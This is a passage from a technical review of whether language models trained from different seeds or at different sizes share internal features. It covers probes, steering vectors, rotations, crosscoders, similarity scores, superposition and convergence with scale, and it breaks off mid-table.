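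Comparing the effects of matched latents can reveal differences that comparing their directions misses. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effect of removing a latent from DINOv2, an image model, with the effect of removing its match from another seed. A larger share of pairs passed this test in layer 11 than in layer 6, so some latents with matching directions did not have matching effects.

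## Comparing the features of separately trained models

The last two sections described disagreements between sparse autoencoders trained on the same language model. Language models trained from different seeds may also represent the same features in different coordinates. A direction that detects a feature in one model can then fail to detect it in another model that represents the feature just as well.

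### The same information in rotated coordinates

A *probe* is a direction w whose dot product with an activation vector h is high when a feature is present and low when it is absent. Suppose model B's activations are a rotation of model A's, so that h_B = R h_A for every token. In two dimensions, R could be a quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). If x measures whether a text is in French and y whether it is in the past tense, the probe (1, 0) gives x in model A. In model B the same probe gives −y, the past-tense score with its sign flipped. The rotated probe (0, 1) gives x in model B.

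Rotating the probe along with the activations preserves its output in any number of dimensions, because (Rw)·(Rh_A) = w·h_A. The unrotated probe computes w·(Rh_A), which equals (Rᵀw)·h_A, so it acts like a probe along Rᵀw in model A. After a random rotation in 768 dimensions, the cosine between Rᵀw and w is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, in magnitude.

A probe with such a small cosine performs close to chance. Suppose that texts with and without the feature differ on average by three standard deviations along w and not at all in directions perpendicular to it, and that each group varies equally in all directions. The original probe then ranks a text with the feature above one without it 98% of the time. Along a direction with a cosine of 0.036, the gap is 0.11 standard deviations, and a probe ranks the pair correctly 53% of the time (or 47% if the cosine is negative).

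Two models can share every feature even if no single probe works on both, so when a probe trained on one model fails on the other, that is not evidence that the second model lacks the feature. To transfer a probe between models, researchers run the same text through both and find the rotation that brings one model's activations closest to the other's, a method called *orthogonal Procrustes*.

### Moving an autoencoder between seeds

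McCann tested whether autoencoders transfer between the nine seeds of Pythia-70m. At every internal site, an autoencoder trained on one seed's residual stream had negative explained variance on another seed's, meaning that it reconstructed the activations less accurately than always predicting their mean would. After a Procrustes rotation, fitted on a single batch to align the two seeds' activations, the explained variance was between 0.85 and 0.99, within 0.025 of what the autoencoder achieved on its own model.

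This is the most direct evidence that models trained from two different seeds hold much the same content in rotated form. However, it comes from a very small model. Explained variance also depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, so two models could differ in many rare features without lowering the explained variance much.

McCann also trained autoencoders on models trained from different seeds and compared their decoder directions without any rotation. The best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. McCann's interpretation is that the decoders align while the encoders work in rotated coordinates, so decoder cosines can be high even though the autoencoders fail to transfer. This is hard to accept, because each decoder has to build reconstructions in its own model's coordinates. If those coordinates differ by a random rotation, even the best match among thousands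 of latents should have a cosine below about 0.2. The high cosines may instead come from a random initialization that the autoencoders shared, if many latents barely moved from it, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found in a TopK transcoder.

Results on whether steering vectors transfer between seeds are also puzzling, and the question remains open. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, often the average activation on one kind of text minus the average on another. McCann first tried transferring these vectors between seeds of a toy transformer with 104,448 parameters that checks sequences of brackets. Some of the seeds shared frozen input and output weights. Vectors tied to the shared output weights transferred cleanly, while others had a partial or even an inverted effect. Between the Pythia seeds, which share no weights, the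 effects were always inverted. A random rotation between seeds would not explain this, because an unrotated vector should then have almost no effect and a correctly rotated one should work normally.

### Probes and steering vectors between different models

Most other transfer experiments use models that differ in size, family or training data. Transfer between such models is a harder test than transfer between models that differ only in seed, so success suggests that a new seed alone should not prevent transfer.

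*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared small models, each trained on a single, different language. On one set of translated sentences, the CKA between the models' last layers averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs. A single rotation, fitted on translated sentences, was enough to align one model's activations with another's. More flexible maps reconstructed the activations more accurately but were worse for finding a sentence's translation. The team also inserted rotated activations from the English model into the German model as the German model completed factual sentences, and in most cases its prediction changed to the English model's answer.

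Maps also work between models of different sizes, though less reliably for steering. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes transferred from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia-160m. Steering vectors that change the language of a response transferred from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B almost perfectly for some languages and hardly at all for others. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a map fitted only on the two models' output vectors for each token. Steering vectors mapped this way from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter model in most cases.

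If the map between two models is more than a rotation, probes and steering vectors have to be converted differently. For example, model B's activations might equal model A's except that the first coordinate is doubled, so (x, y) becomes (2x, y). The probe (1, 1) computes x + y in model A, and it has to become (0.5, 1) to compute the same sum in model B. The steering vector (1, 1) raises x and y by 1 each in model A, and the equivalent vector in model B is (2, 1). Stretching a coordinate shrinks the probe's entry and enlarges the steering vector's, whereas a rotation changes both vectors in the same way.

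In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, applying the correct rule to each. They used maps fitted on neutral text and tested 12 combinations of concept and model pair. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance above chance, so a probe that ranks pairs of texts correctly 97% of the time would still do so 88% to 93% of the time after the move. Steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 cases.

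This suggests that the models are more alike in how a concept can be read from them than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is weak. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment worse than neutral text, so they may account for some of the loss.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested how much a more flexible map improves on a rotation, using 17 language models from five families. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. They also measured side effects on about 2,500 other words, since a direction for "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy"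 more than that of "carburetor".

| Map from model A to model B | Correlation with the effects of B's own vector, middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs | 0 or less | 0 or less |

The rotation did about 92% as well as the best linear map. Part of the reason may be the normalisation before each layer, which a rotation does not disturb. Stretching the residual stream unevenly would change the sizes of different vectors by different factors. Because the normalisation divides each vector by its size, no fixed matrix could undo the effect. Murphy and Brostow conclude that a model's function fixes the angles in its residual stream, which makes angles worth comparing. Two trained models could still have different angles, so the similarity between their angles is an empirical finding.

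### Comparing how paired latents are arranged

Researchers can avoid fitting a map by using a score that ignores rotation. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for autoencoders trained on different language models. They ran the same web text through both models and paired each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it best. Each pair supplies one row in each of two tables, which hold the decoder directions from model A and model B. They then compared the tables with two scores:

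- *SVCCA* (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) first drops the directions along which a table's rows vary little. It then finds a weighted sum of columns in each table such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the rows. After repeating this for further sums, it averages the correlations.
- *RSA* (representational similarity analysis) measures the distance between every two latents within each model and correlates the ranks of the two lists of distances. The score is high if, for example, the latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are closer to each other than to the latent for "red" in both models.

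RSA is stricter, because an uneven stretch changes the distances, while the weighted sums in SVCCA can compensate for it. For the baseline, the team paired latents at random:

| Autoencoders compared | SVCCA | Random pairs | RSA | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 11, and Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 | 0.0004 |
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, layer 12 | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |

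Even a model and its own fine-tuned version reached an RSA score of only 0.25, so 0.195 is not as low as it looks. Lan and colleagues did not compare two seeds of the same model, so their scores do not show how much changing only the seed matters.

The scores also come from a selected minority of latents. Lan and colleagues removed pairs whose strongest activations were on punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. This left 10% to 30% of the pairs in the main experiments. Removing the punctuation pairs raised the scores significantly, and removing the many-to-one pairs raised them slightly.

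Some filtering is reasonable because the pairing rule gives every latent a partner, even one with no real counterpart, and these false pairs lower the score. But the keyword rule selects latents that already respond to similar text. A score of 0.70 therefore means that latents with similar functions are arranged similarly, not that the two models share 70% of their features. The random baseline shows that the pairing matters, but it doesn't correct for the selection.

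Groups of latents about a single topic also scored above random pairs. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, SVCCA was 0.59 for 228 latents about time (random pairs: 0.05) and 0.83 for 24 latents about emotions (random pairs: 0.15). The baseline is higher for the smaller group because weighted sums of many columns can more easily fit by chance when there are few latents (rows). Between two Gemma models, 21 latents about countries scored 0.39 against a baseline of 0.17, but the difference was not significant.

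The autoencoders also limit these scores. When Lan and colleagues trained two autoencoders with different seeds on the same Pythia-70m model, similarity for the same layer averaged only 0.376. These autoencoders were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public ones, so better training would probably raise the figure. Without a same-model baseline for each pair of models, a score below 1 could reflect differences between the models, between the autoencoders, or both.

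### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder* replaces the two dictionaries with one. Each latent has a single activation for a given piece of text but two decoder directions, one for each model. If fᵢ is the activation of latent i, the reconstructions are

x̂_A = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ and x̂_B = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

and training minimizes

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. (Some versions limit the number of active latents instead.) Each decoder direction is in its own model's coordinates, so a rotation between the models causes no difficulty. The *relative decoder norm*, ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖), indicates whether a latent is shared. It is 0.5 if the latent contributes equally to both reconstructions, 1 if it contributes only to A's and 0 if it contributes only to B's.

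Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that this objective favours shared latents, because a shared latent reduces both reconstruction errors but takes up only one place in the dictionary. In simulations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two models, crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. In a crosscoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89.

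To counter the bias, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some latents for each model by fixing the other model's decoder direction at zero. In the simulations, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. With 5% of the dictionary reserved, they found a Qwen latent for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Steering with these latents changed the models' answers accordingly. They chose the 5% figure, so it does not measure how much of each model is exclusive. Such differences probably come from training data, which two seeds of one model share.

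They also used the shared latents to translate steering vectors from Llama to Qwen. They found the latents whose Llama directions were closest to a sycophancy vector and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions, weighted by closeness. The resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) applied crosscoders to two small models trained from scratch on the same text, in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. One model was an ordinary five-layer transformer, and the other was a *mixture of experts*, in which each MLP layer consists of several smaller blocks and a router chooses which of them process each token. The standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their two decoder directions had a cosine near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the standard objective overstates sharing when two models'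 activations differ substantially.

That conclusion may be right, given the bias in the objective, but the cosines are poor evidence for it. Separately trained models generally use different coordinates, so even a perfectly shared feature should have two decoder directions with a cosine near zero. The cosine is informative when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights. To correct the supposed overstatement, Chaudhari and colleagues forced some latents to have identical decoder directions in both models. This guarantees a cosine of 1 for those latents, but it requires common coordinates that the models may not have.

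The final crosscoder had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 that belonged mainly to the ordinary model and 910 mainly to the mixture of experts. About 82% were shared, but this figure depends on counting any latent with a relative norm between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared. A latent counted as shared can also combine two different features that often occur together, such as fur in one model and dog bodies in the other, because using both directions reduces the reconstruction error for both models.

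### How superposition lowers similarity scores

So far, a rotation has been the main obstacle to comparing models. Superposition creates another, which no rotation can remove. Suppose that two models each store the same three features, F, G and H, in two neurons, with these directions:

| | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Model B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |

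If the features are never negative and only one is present at a time, each model preserves all of them. In model A, for example, (0, 2) can only mean that G has the value 2, and (0, −2) can only mean that H has the value 2. But G and H point in opposite directions in model A, while F and H do in model B. Rotation preserves the angles between features, so it can't turn one arrangement into the other.

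The usual scores all fall below 1. If the features are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount, the best one-to-one matching of neurons gives an average correlation of 0.71. A linear regression from one model's neurons to the other's explains 67% of the variance. For linear CKA, a simple version of the score, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derive the formula

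CKA ≈ ⟨G_A, G_B⟩ / (‖G_A‖ ‖G_B‖)

where G_A lists the dot products between all the feature directions in model A, and G_B does the same for model B. In the example, both tables have 1 on the diagonal. The only other non-zero entries are −1 for G and H in model A and −1 for F and H in model B. The matching entries multiply and add up to 3, while the squares of each table's entries add up to 5, so CKA is 3/5, or 0.6. RSA has the same formula when it compares tables of similarities between texts.

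The score falls as the number of features per neuron grows. Liu and colleagues show that if two models arrange the same n features independently and at random in m neurons, and n is much larger than m, the expected score is about m/n. With ten features per neuron, models with identical features would score only about 0.1. The scores can also rank pairs of models in the wrong order. In their simulations, some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs with identical features packed them into fewer neurons.

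### How much disentangling recovers

If superposition lowers the score, separating the features before comparing the models should raise it. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, autoencoders trained with access to the true features brought the score close to 1, provided there were enough neurons to recover the features. Autoencoders trained only on the activations reversed much of the drop in the score.

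Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of toy networks from different seeds to store 64 sparse features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Each network learned its own arrangement of the features. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all the features, but almost every neuron's best match in the other network scored below 0.5. Comparing autoencoder latents instead of neurons raised the matching score considerably for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. With 8 neurons the score fell, perhaps because those two networks had fewer features in common.

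The evidence from trained networks comes from vision models. Longon and colleagues compared two seeds each of ResNet50 and a vision transformer, both trained to classify images. Matching autoencoder latents instead of neurons raised the matching score in both tested layers of the transformer and in the deeper layer of ResNet50, but lowered it in ResNet50's intermediate layer. In regression, one network's latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did, but predicting latents from latents worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons. Longon and colleagues suggest that this is because the errors of the two autoencoders add up.

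Liu and colleagues also tested pairs of layers from the pretrained vision models DINO and CLIP, and in most of them latents scored higher than neurons. However, this comparison favours the latents, because the training objective rewarded each model's latents for reconstructing the other model's activations, and there were twice as many latents as neurons. Both factors could raise the latents' scores even without superposition.

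Neither set of experiments measures how much superposition lowers scores between two seeds of a language model. The effect is probably smaller than for random arrangements, at least for the features that account for most of the variance. If those features were arranged independently in each Pythia-70m seed, one rotation could not have restored an explained variance of 0.85 or more. Bali and colleagues also found high CKA between residual streams, which suggests the same. Rare features contribute little to either measure, so their arrangement could still differ greatly from seed to seed.

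## Whether differences shrink or become harder to detect as models grow

Measurements so far conflict on whether models trained from different seeds become more alike as they grow. Their predictions become more similar, but GPT-2 medium has a smaller share of matching neurons than GPT-2 small. Two hypotheses could explain this. The *convergence hypothesis* is that larger models differ less between seeds in everything they represent, and that measurements suggesting otherwise are misleading. The *hidden-difference hypothesis* is that larger models are more alike in their common features but also learn many more rare ones, which vary from seed to seed and barely affect average scores.

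| | Convergence | Hidden difference |
|---|---|---|
| Common features | Seeds share more of them as size grows | The same |
| Rare features | Seeds share more of these too | More and more features appear in only one seed |
| Maps fitted between seeds | The error shrinks in every direction | The error shrinks overall but persists in directions where activations vary little |

Both hypotheses predict better agreement on common features, so we cannot tell them apart from a rising average score. Both could also be partly right. A larger model might more reliably learn a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, but also start to learn features that occur once in a hundred million tokens and depend on the seed.

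### The argument for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks are approaching one shared statistical model of the world, even if some train on images and others on text. If this is true of networks with different data and designs, it should certainly be true of networks that differ only in seed.

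Part of the argument is that each task a network has to perform rules out some representations, so fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few. Predicting text involves a vast number of tasks, from grammar to geography. But a task constrains training only as far as it affects the loss, and a fact that matters for one token in ten million rules out very few representations. The argument is therefore strong only for common features.

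Huh and colleagues also argue that if one representation is best, small networks may lack the capacity to express it and so learn different approximations, while large networks can all get close to it. This argument does not apply to addition modulo 113, which has no single best representation because different frequencies work equally well.

Larger networks can also fit the same data in more ways, which by itself would make them more varied. Huh and colleagues counter that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks. This narrows the range of solutions, but it doesn't determine which one a network learns when several are equally simple.

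They also suggest what the shared representation could be. In a simplified world, they show that networks trained to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs end up with vectors that satisfy

f(a)·f(b) = ln [P(a | b) / P(a)] + c

where P(a) is how often a occurs overall, P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b, and c is a constant. If a makes up 1% of all observations but 8% of those near b, the logarithm is ln 8, or about 2.1. Two networks of equal width with the same dot products for every pair can differ only by a rotation, which is roughly what McCann found between seeds of Pythia-70m. However, the proof assumes that each observation preserves all the information about the event behind it, and it does not cover next-token prediction.

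### The evidence and its critics

Huh and colleagues measured similarity with *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each item, they found the k closest items in each model and calculated the fraction that appeared in both lists. For example, if a photograph's ten nearest photographs and its caption's ten nearest captions include two of the same image–caption pairs, the item scores 0.2. The final score is the average over all items.

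Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike internally. On 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models. The highest similarity score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the image–text score depends heavily on the number of items from which neighbours are drawn. With k = 10, it fell from 0.135 for 1,024 items to 0.008 for 15 million. A small collection may contain only a few pictures of cars, so these become a car's nearest neighbours in both models. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose in a vision model but a caption about the same make in a language model. When k was set to 1%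 of the collection, the score stayed stable, which suggests that the models share broad categories but not finer distinctions.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the drop to the size of the collection, because the k nearest neighbours of an item are closer to it in a larger collection. This cannot explain the whole drop, since pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

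Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones do not continue the trend on reasoning benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) replied in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the captions account for much of the problem. Across 21 language models, scores on a general knowledge test correlated with similarity to a vision model at 0.46 when similarity was measured on the Wikipedia captions, and at 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so a caption's cleanness seems to matter more than its length. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with similarity.

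A different criticism concerns the similarity scores themselves. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA tends to be higher for wider models even if their activations are unrelated. Deeper models also get an advantage when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers, because there are more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the items so that images no longer matched their captions, and recomputed the final score many times. If τ is the value that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

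(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.80 with τ = 0.75 becomes 0.20.

After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and language-model performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall arrangement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise describes the trend with performance as limited to nearest-neighbour overlap. That description is too strong, because uncalibrated CKA also rose with performance, and calibrated CKA was still correlated with it, though more weakly.

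Most of this dispute has little bearing on seeds. Language models that differ only in seed share the same training text and architecture, so their representations can match closely even if those of image and text models never do. The more relevant comparisons, between language models, favour convergence. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models arranged captions of images from the same category. Even across model families, the similarity scores (RSA) were between 0.94 and 0.98.

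However, these comparisons can miss differences. The usual procedure averages a language model's activations over all the tokens in a caption, which dilutes any feature active on only one token. It also tests only the features that captions activate.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives more direct support for convergence. It compared the PolyPythias models' predictions with next-token frequencies in the training data and found that randomness in training affected larger models less. It interprets this to mean that a model of a given size learns a stable set of predictions plus some noise from the seed. The result concerns outputs, not internal features, and agrees with what Fehlauer and colleagues found using KL divergence.

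### The argument for hidden differences

The hidden-difference hypothesis assumes that larger models learn more rare features, that models trained from different seeds can differ most in how they represent those features, and that average scores mostly reflect common features.

There is little direct evidence that larger models learn more rare features, because nobody has a complete list of the features in any model. It is plausible, though, because in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, a network with too little capacity kept the most important features and dropped the rest. This suggests that a larger model would use its extra capacity for features that reduce the loss less. Wider autoencoder dictionaries do recover more features, but those experiments vary the size of the autoencoder while keeping the model the same.

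There is better, though mixed, evidence that rare features vary more. Fehlauer and colleagues found less agreement on rare tokens, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents are active less often. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that context-specific features vary substantially between autoencoder seeds.

Rarity only weakly predicts whether an individual latent will return under a new autoencoder seed. Lim and colleagues tried to predict this for latents of Pythia-70m, using statistics from a single run. They measured success by the chance of ranking a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5. Activation frequency scored 0.61, a latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary scored 0.82, and six statistics together scored 0.87.

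Latents in crowded parts of the dictionary were more likely to reappear across runs, the opposite of what the team expected. One of their explanations is that crowded regions represent important concepts, for which every run learns latents. If so, a rare feature in an important region might be quite stable. But the test excluded latents that were active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. These made up less than 3% of the dictionary, but the rare-feature argument applies most to them.

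The same experiments show no new kind of instability in larger models, at least up to 410 million parameters. A classifier trained on latents from Pythia-70m scored 0.819 on latents from Pythia-410m, almost as high as one trained on Pythia-410m latents (0.831). The properties that make a latent likely to reappear seem to be much the same at both sizes.

The premise about average scores is the easiest to establish. Suppose that the feature of rank r is active in proportion to 1/r, so the tenth most common feature is active a tenth as often as the most common one. Suppose also that two seeds share the most common features and differ in the rest:

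| Invented example | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Features in each seed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Features that both seeds share | 800 | 7,500 |
| Features found only in that seed | 200 | 2,500 |
| Share of features in common | 80% | 75% |
| Share of activations from common features | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The larger model has more than twelve times as many features that depend on the seed, but a score weighted by activity rises slightly.

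Scores that give more weight to directions with high variance can hide differences in a similar way. When Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models using only three main directions, RSA was 0.75. Adding the remaining directions lowered it to 0.55. Those three directions supplied 80% of the weight in CKA, so CKA was high even though much of the rest differed between the models. Two language models that differ only in their seed may have no such gap.

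Similar losses can also hide differences between models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models that differed in starting weights, data order or both. Their losses had a standard deviation of only about 0.008, but combining the models improved predictions, which is possible only if they predict different things. Varying only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of the improvement.

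### What a direct test would measure

To test this directly, researchers would train one architecture at several sizes, with several seeds at each size. They would then group the features by how often they occur in text and compare, between sizes, the share of each group that matches across seeds. Under the convergence hypothesis, the match rate rises with size in every group and the number of unmatched features falls. If the match rate rises only for common features while unmatched ones accumulate among the rarest, the hidden-difference hypothesis is right. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

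The closest evidence is about predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread in predictions across seeds, and hard tokens account for a growing share of it as models get larger. That could reflect hidden differences, but the total spread also fell by almost half in the Delphi models, so disagreement on hard tokens would have increased in absolute terms only if their share had nearly doubled. Models trained from different seeds may therefore be converging on hard tokens too, but more slowly.

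### How width can distort a comparison

A fixed threshold can make wider models look less alike even when they have the same features. Suppose that two autoencoders both find a feature whose true direction u has length 1, but each adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d coordinates. The noise hardly changes the expected dot product of the two estimates, which stays at 1, but it raises the squared length of each to about 1 + dσ². Their expected cosine is therefore roughly

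1 / (1 + dσ²)

With σ = 0.02, this is 0.77 in 768 dimensions (the width of GPT-2 small) and 0.38 in 4,096 (the width of Llama 3 8B). With a threshold of 0.7, the feature would count as shared in the smaller model and missing in the larger one. The value drops below 0.7 at about 1,070 dimensions.

But a cosine of 0.38 would be a clear match in 4,096 dimensions, where two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 and the best of 131,072 random candidates would reach only about 0.07.

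The calculation assumes that the noise per coordinate stays constant as models get wider, which may be wrong. If the total amount of noise stays constant instead, σ falls to about 0.009 in 4,096 dimensions and the expected cosine remains 0.77. Which assumption better fits trained autoencoders is an open question.

The full distribution of cosines could help show whether noise or missing features explain the lower match rate in Llama. Paulo and Belrose found two distinct groups of latents, one with close counterparts and one paired with largely unrelated latents. If noise is the cause, the group with close counterparts should have lower cosines in Llama than in smaller models. If features are missing, that group should have similar cosines but contain fewer latents. Comparing when matched latents are active, as Lim and colleagues did, would also help, because correlations between activations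 do not depend on the cosine threshold.

Other scores err in the opposite direction. If two models' activations are unrelated and follow a bell curve with equal variance in all d dimensions, their expected linear CKA on n texts is about d/(n + d). The table compares this with the cosine of two noisy copies of one feature:

| Width | Cosine of two noisy copies (σ = 0.02) | Linear CKA of unrelated activations (1,024 texts) |
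|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 768 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The same increase in width can therefore make identical features look different and unrelated activations look similar. The effect on CKA is smaller in practice, because real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions. It also shrinks with more data, and the last value falls from 0.80 to 0.04 with 100,000 texts. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours does not depend on width. It is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and 1,024 texts.

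Superposition could add to the apparent convergence. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models look more alike because they compress their features less, which would raise similarity scores even if they shared no more features than smaller models do. This effect would disappear if the number of features grew as fast as width, for example because larger models also learn more rare features.

### The size trends side by side

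| Measure | Study | As models grow, seeds look | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities, 14M to 410M | Fehlauer and colleagues | More alike | Learning rate between some sizes |
| Spread between seeds, up to 9.7B | Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | More alike, slowly | Amount of training text, except in Pythia |
| Answers after fine-tuning, five BERT sizes | Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues | About the same | Fine-tuning added more randomness in larger models |
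| Matching neurons, GPT-2 small and medium | Gurnee and colleagues | Less alike | Number of layers and neurons |
| Timing of previous-token heads, 14M to 410M | Trott | Very alike overall | Number of layers and heads |
| Attention patterns, 2 to 12 layers | Bali and colleagues | Less alike in middle layers | Depth; for 12 layers, also width and data |
| Residual stream after a rotation, 70M | McCann | No trend (one size) | Not applicable |
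| Latents under a new autoencoder seed, 70M to 410M | Lim and colleagues | No steady trend | Less autoencoder training at 410M |
| Latents under a new autoencoder seed, 160M and 8B | Paulo and Belrose | Less alike | Dictionary width, corpus and architecture |

Measures of raw predictions, which are the best controlled, suggest that models trained from different seeds become more similar as they grow. The measures that suggest the opposite compare individual components, and in each case something besides overall size could explain the decline in similarity. The autoencoder results concern the measuring tool, since the language model stays fixed.

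The measure most relevant to the hidden-difference hypothesis is the one with no size trend. Repeating McCann's rotation on larger models and reporting the error separately for high-variance and low-variance directions would test the prediction about fitted maps. The PolyPythias models from van der Wal and colleagues would suit this test.

### Controlled comparisons at a billion parameters and above

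Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, tested whether text reveals which seed produced it. They trained three models with 1 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the seed, and had each continue the openings of web pages. The models had nearly identical benchmark scores. A classifier then had to identify which of the three had written a passage:

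| Difference between the three models | Classifier using word counts | Transformer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |
| Starting weights and data order | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Model size (0.5B, 1B and 3B) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The seed has a small but detectable effect at this size. Even with passages of up to 512 tokens, the classifiers were wrong more than half the time. Counting words worked nearly as well as a transformer, so the differences seem to lie mainly in how often the models use particular words or word parts. Data order contributed noticeably here, although Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that it added little to the spread of their small byte-level models. The two studies measured different things, and a slight preference for certain words can be enough to identify a model over a long passage while hardly affecting the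 average divergence per token.

In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and variants that differed only in starting weights, data order or the subset of data used. The variants' output distributions differed but became more similar during training, which fits the slow reconvergence in smaller models. The result reported in the conference abstract concerns outputs, not the internal mechanisms mentioned in the title. The abstract also gives no figures, so it does not show whether the 1.7-billion-parameter variants ended up closer to each other than smaller models do.

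*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of training 3-billion-parameter models on artificial data before ordinary text. It used three seeds with this extra phase and three without. In every category of downstream task, the effect had the same sign for all three seeds. On the grammar test BLiMP, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 percentage points, while the three models without the extra phase differed from each other by 1.6 points. Large effects on behaviour were therefore reproducible at this size, but small ones depended on the seed.

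None of these studies compares neurons, attention heads or autoencoder latents between seeds, and apparently no published interpretability study does so for models of this size. Researchers could repeat the neuron and rotation experiments on DataDecide's finished 1-billion-parameter models without new pretraining.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares internal mechanisms in models of about this size, but the models differ in more than their seed. Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B have different architectures, and Pythia was also trained on different data from the other two. One test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". All three models gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on at least 99.6% of prompts.

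Xu replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages and measured the change in accuracy. *Name-mover heads* attend to the name the model should produce, and *S-inhibition heads* attend to the name it should avoid.

| Model | Most important heads | Effect of disabling them | Effect of disabling previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|
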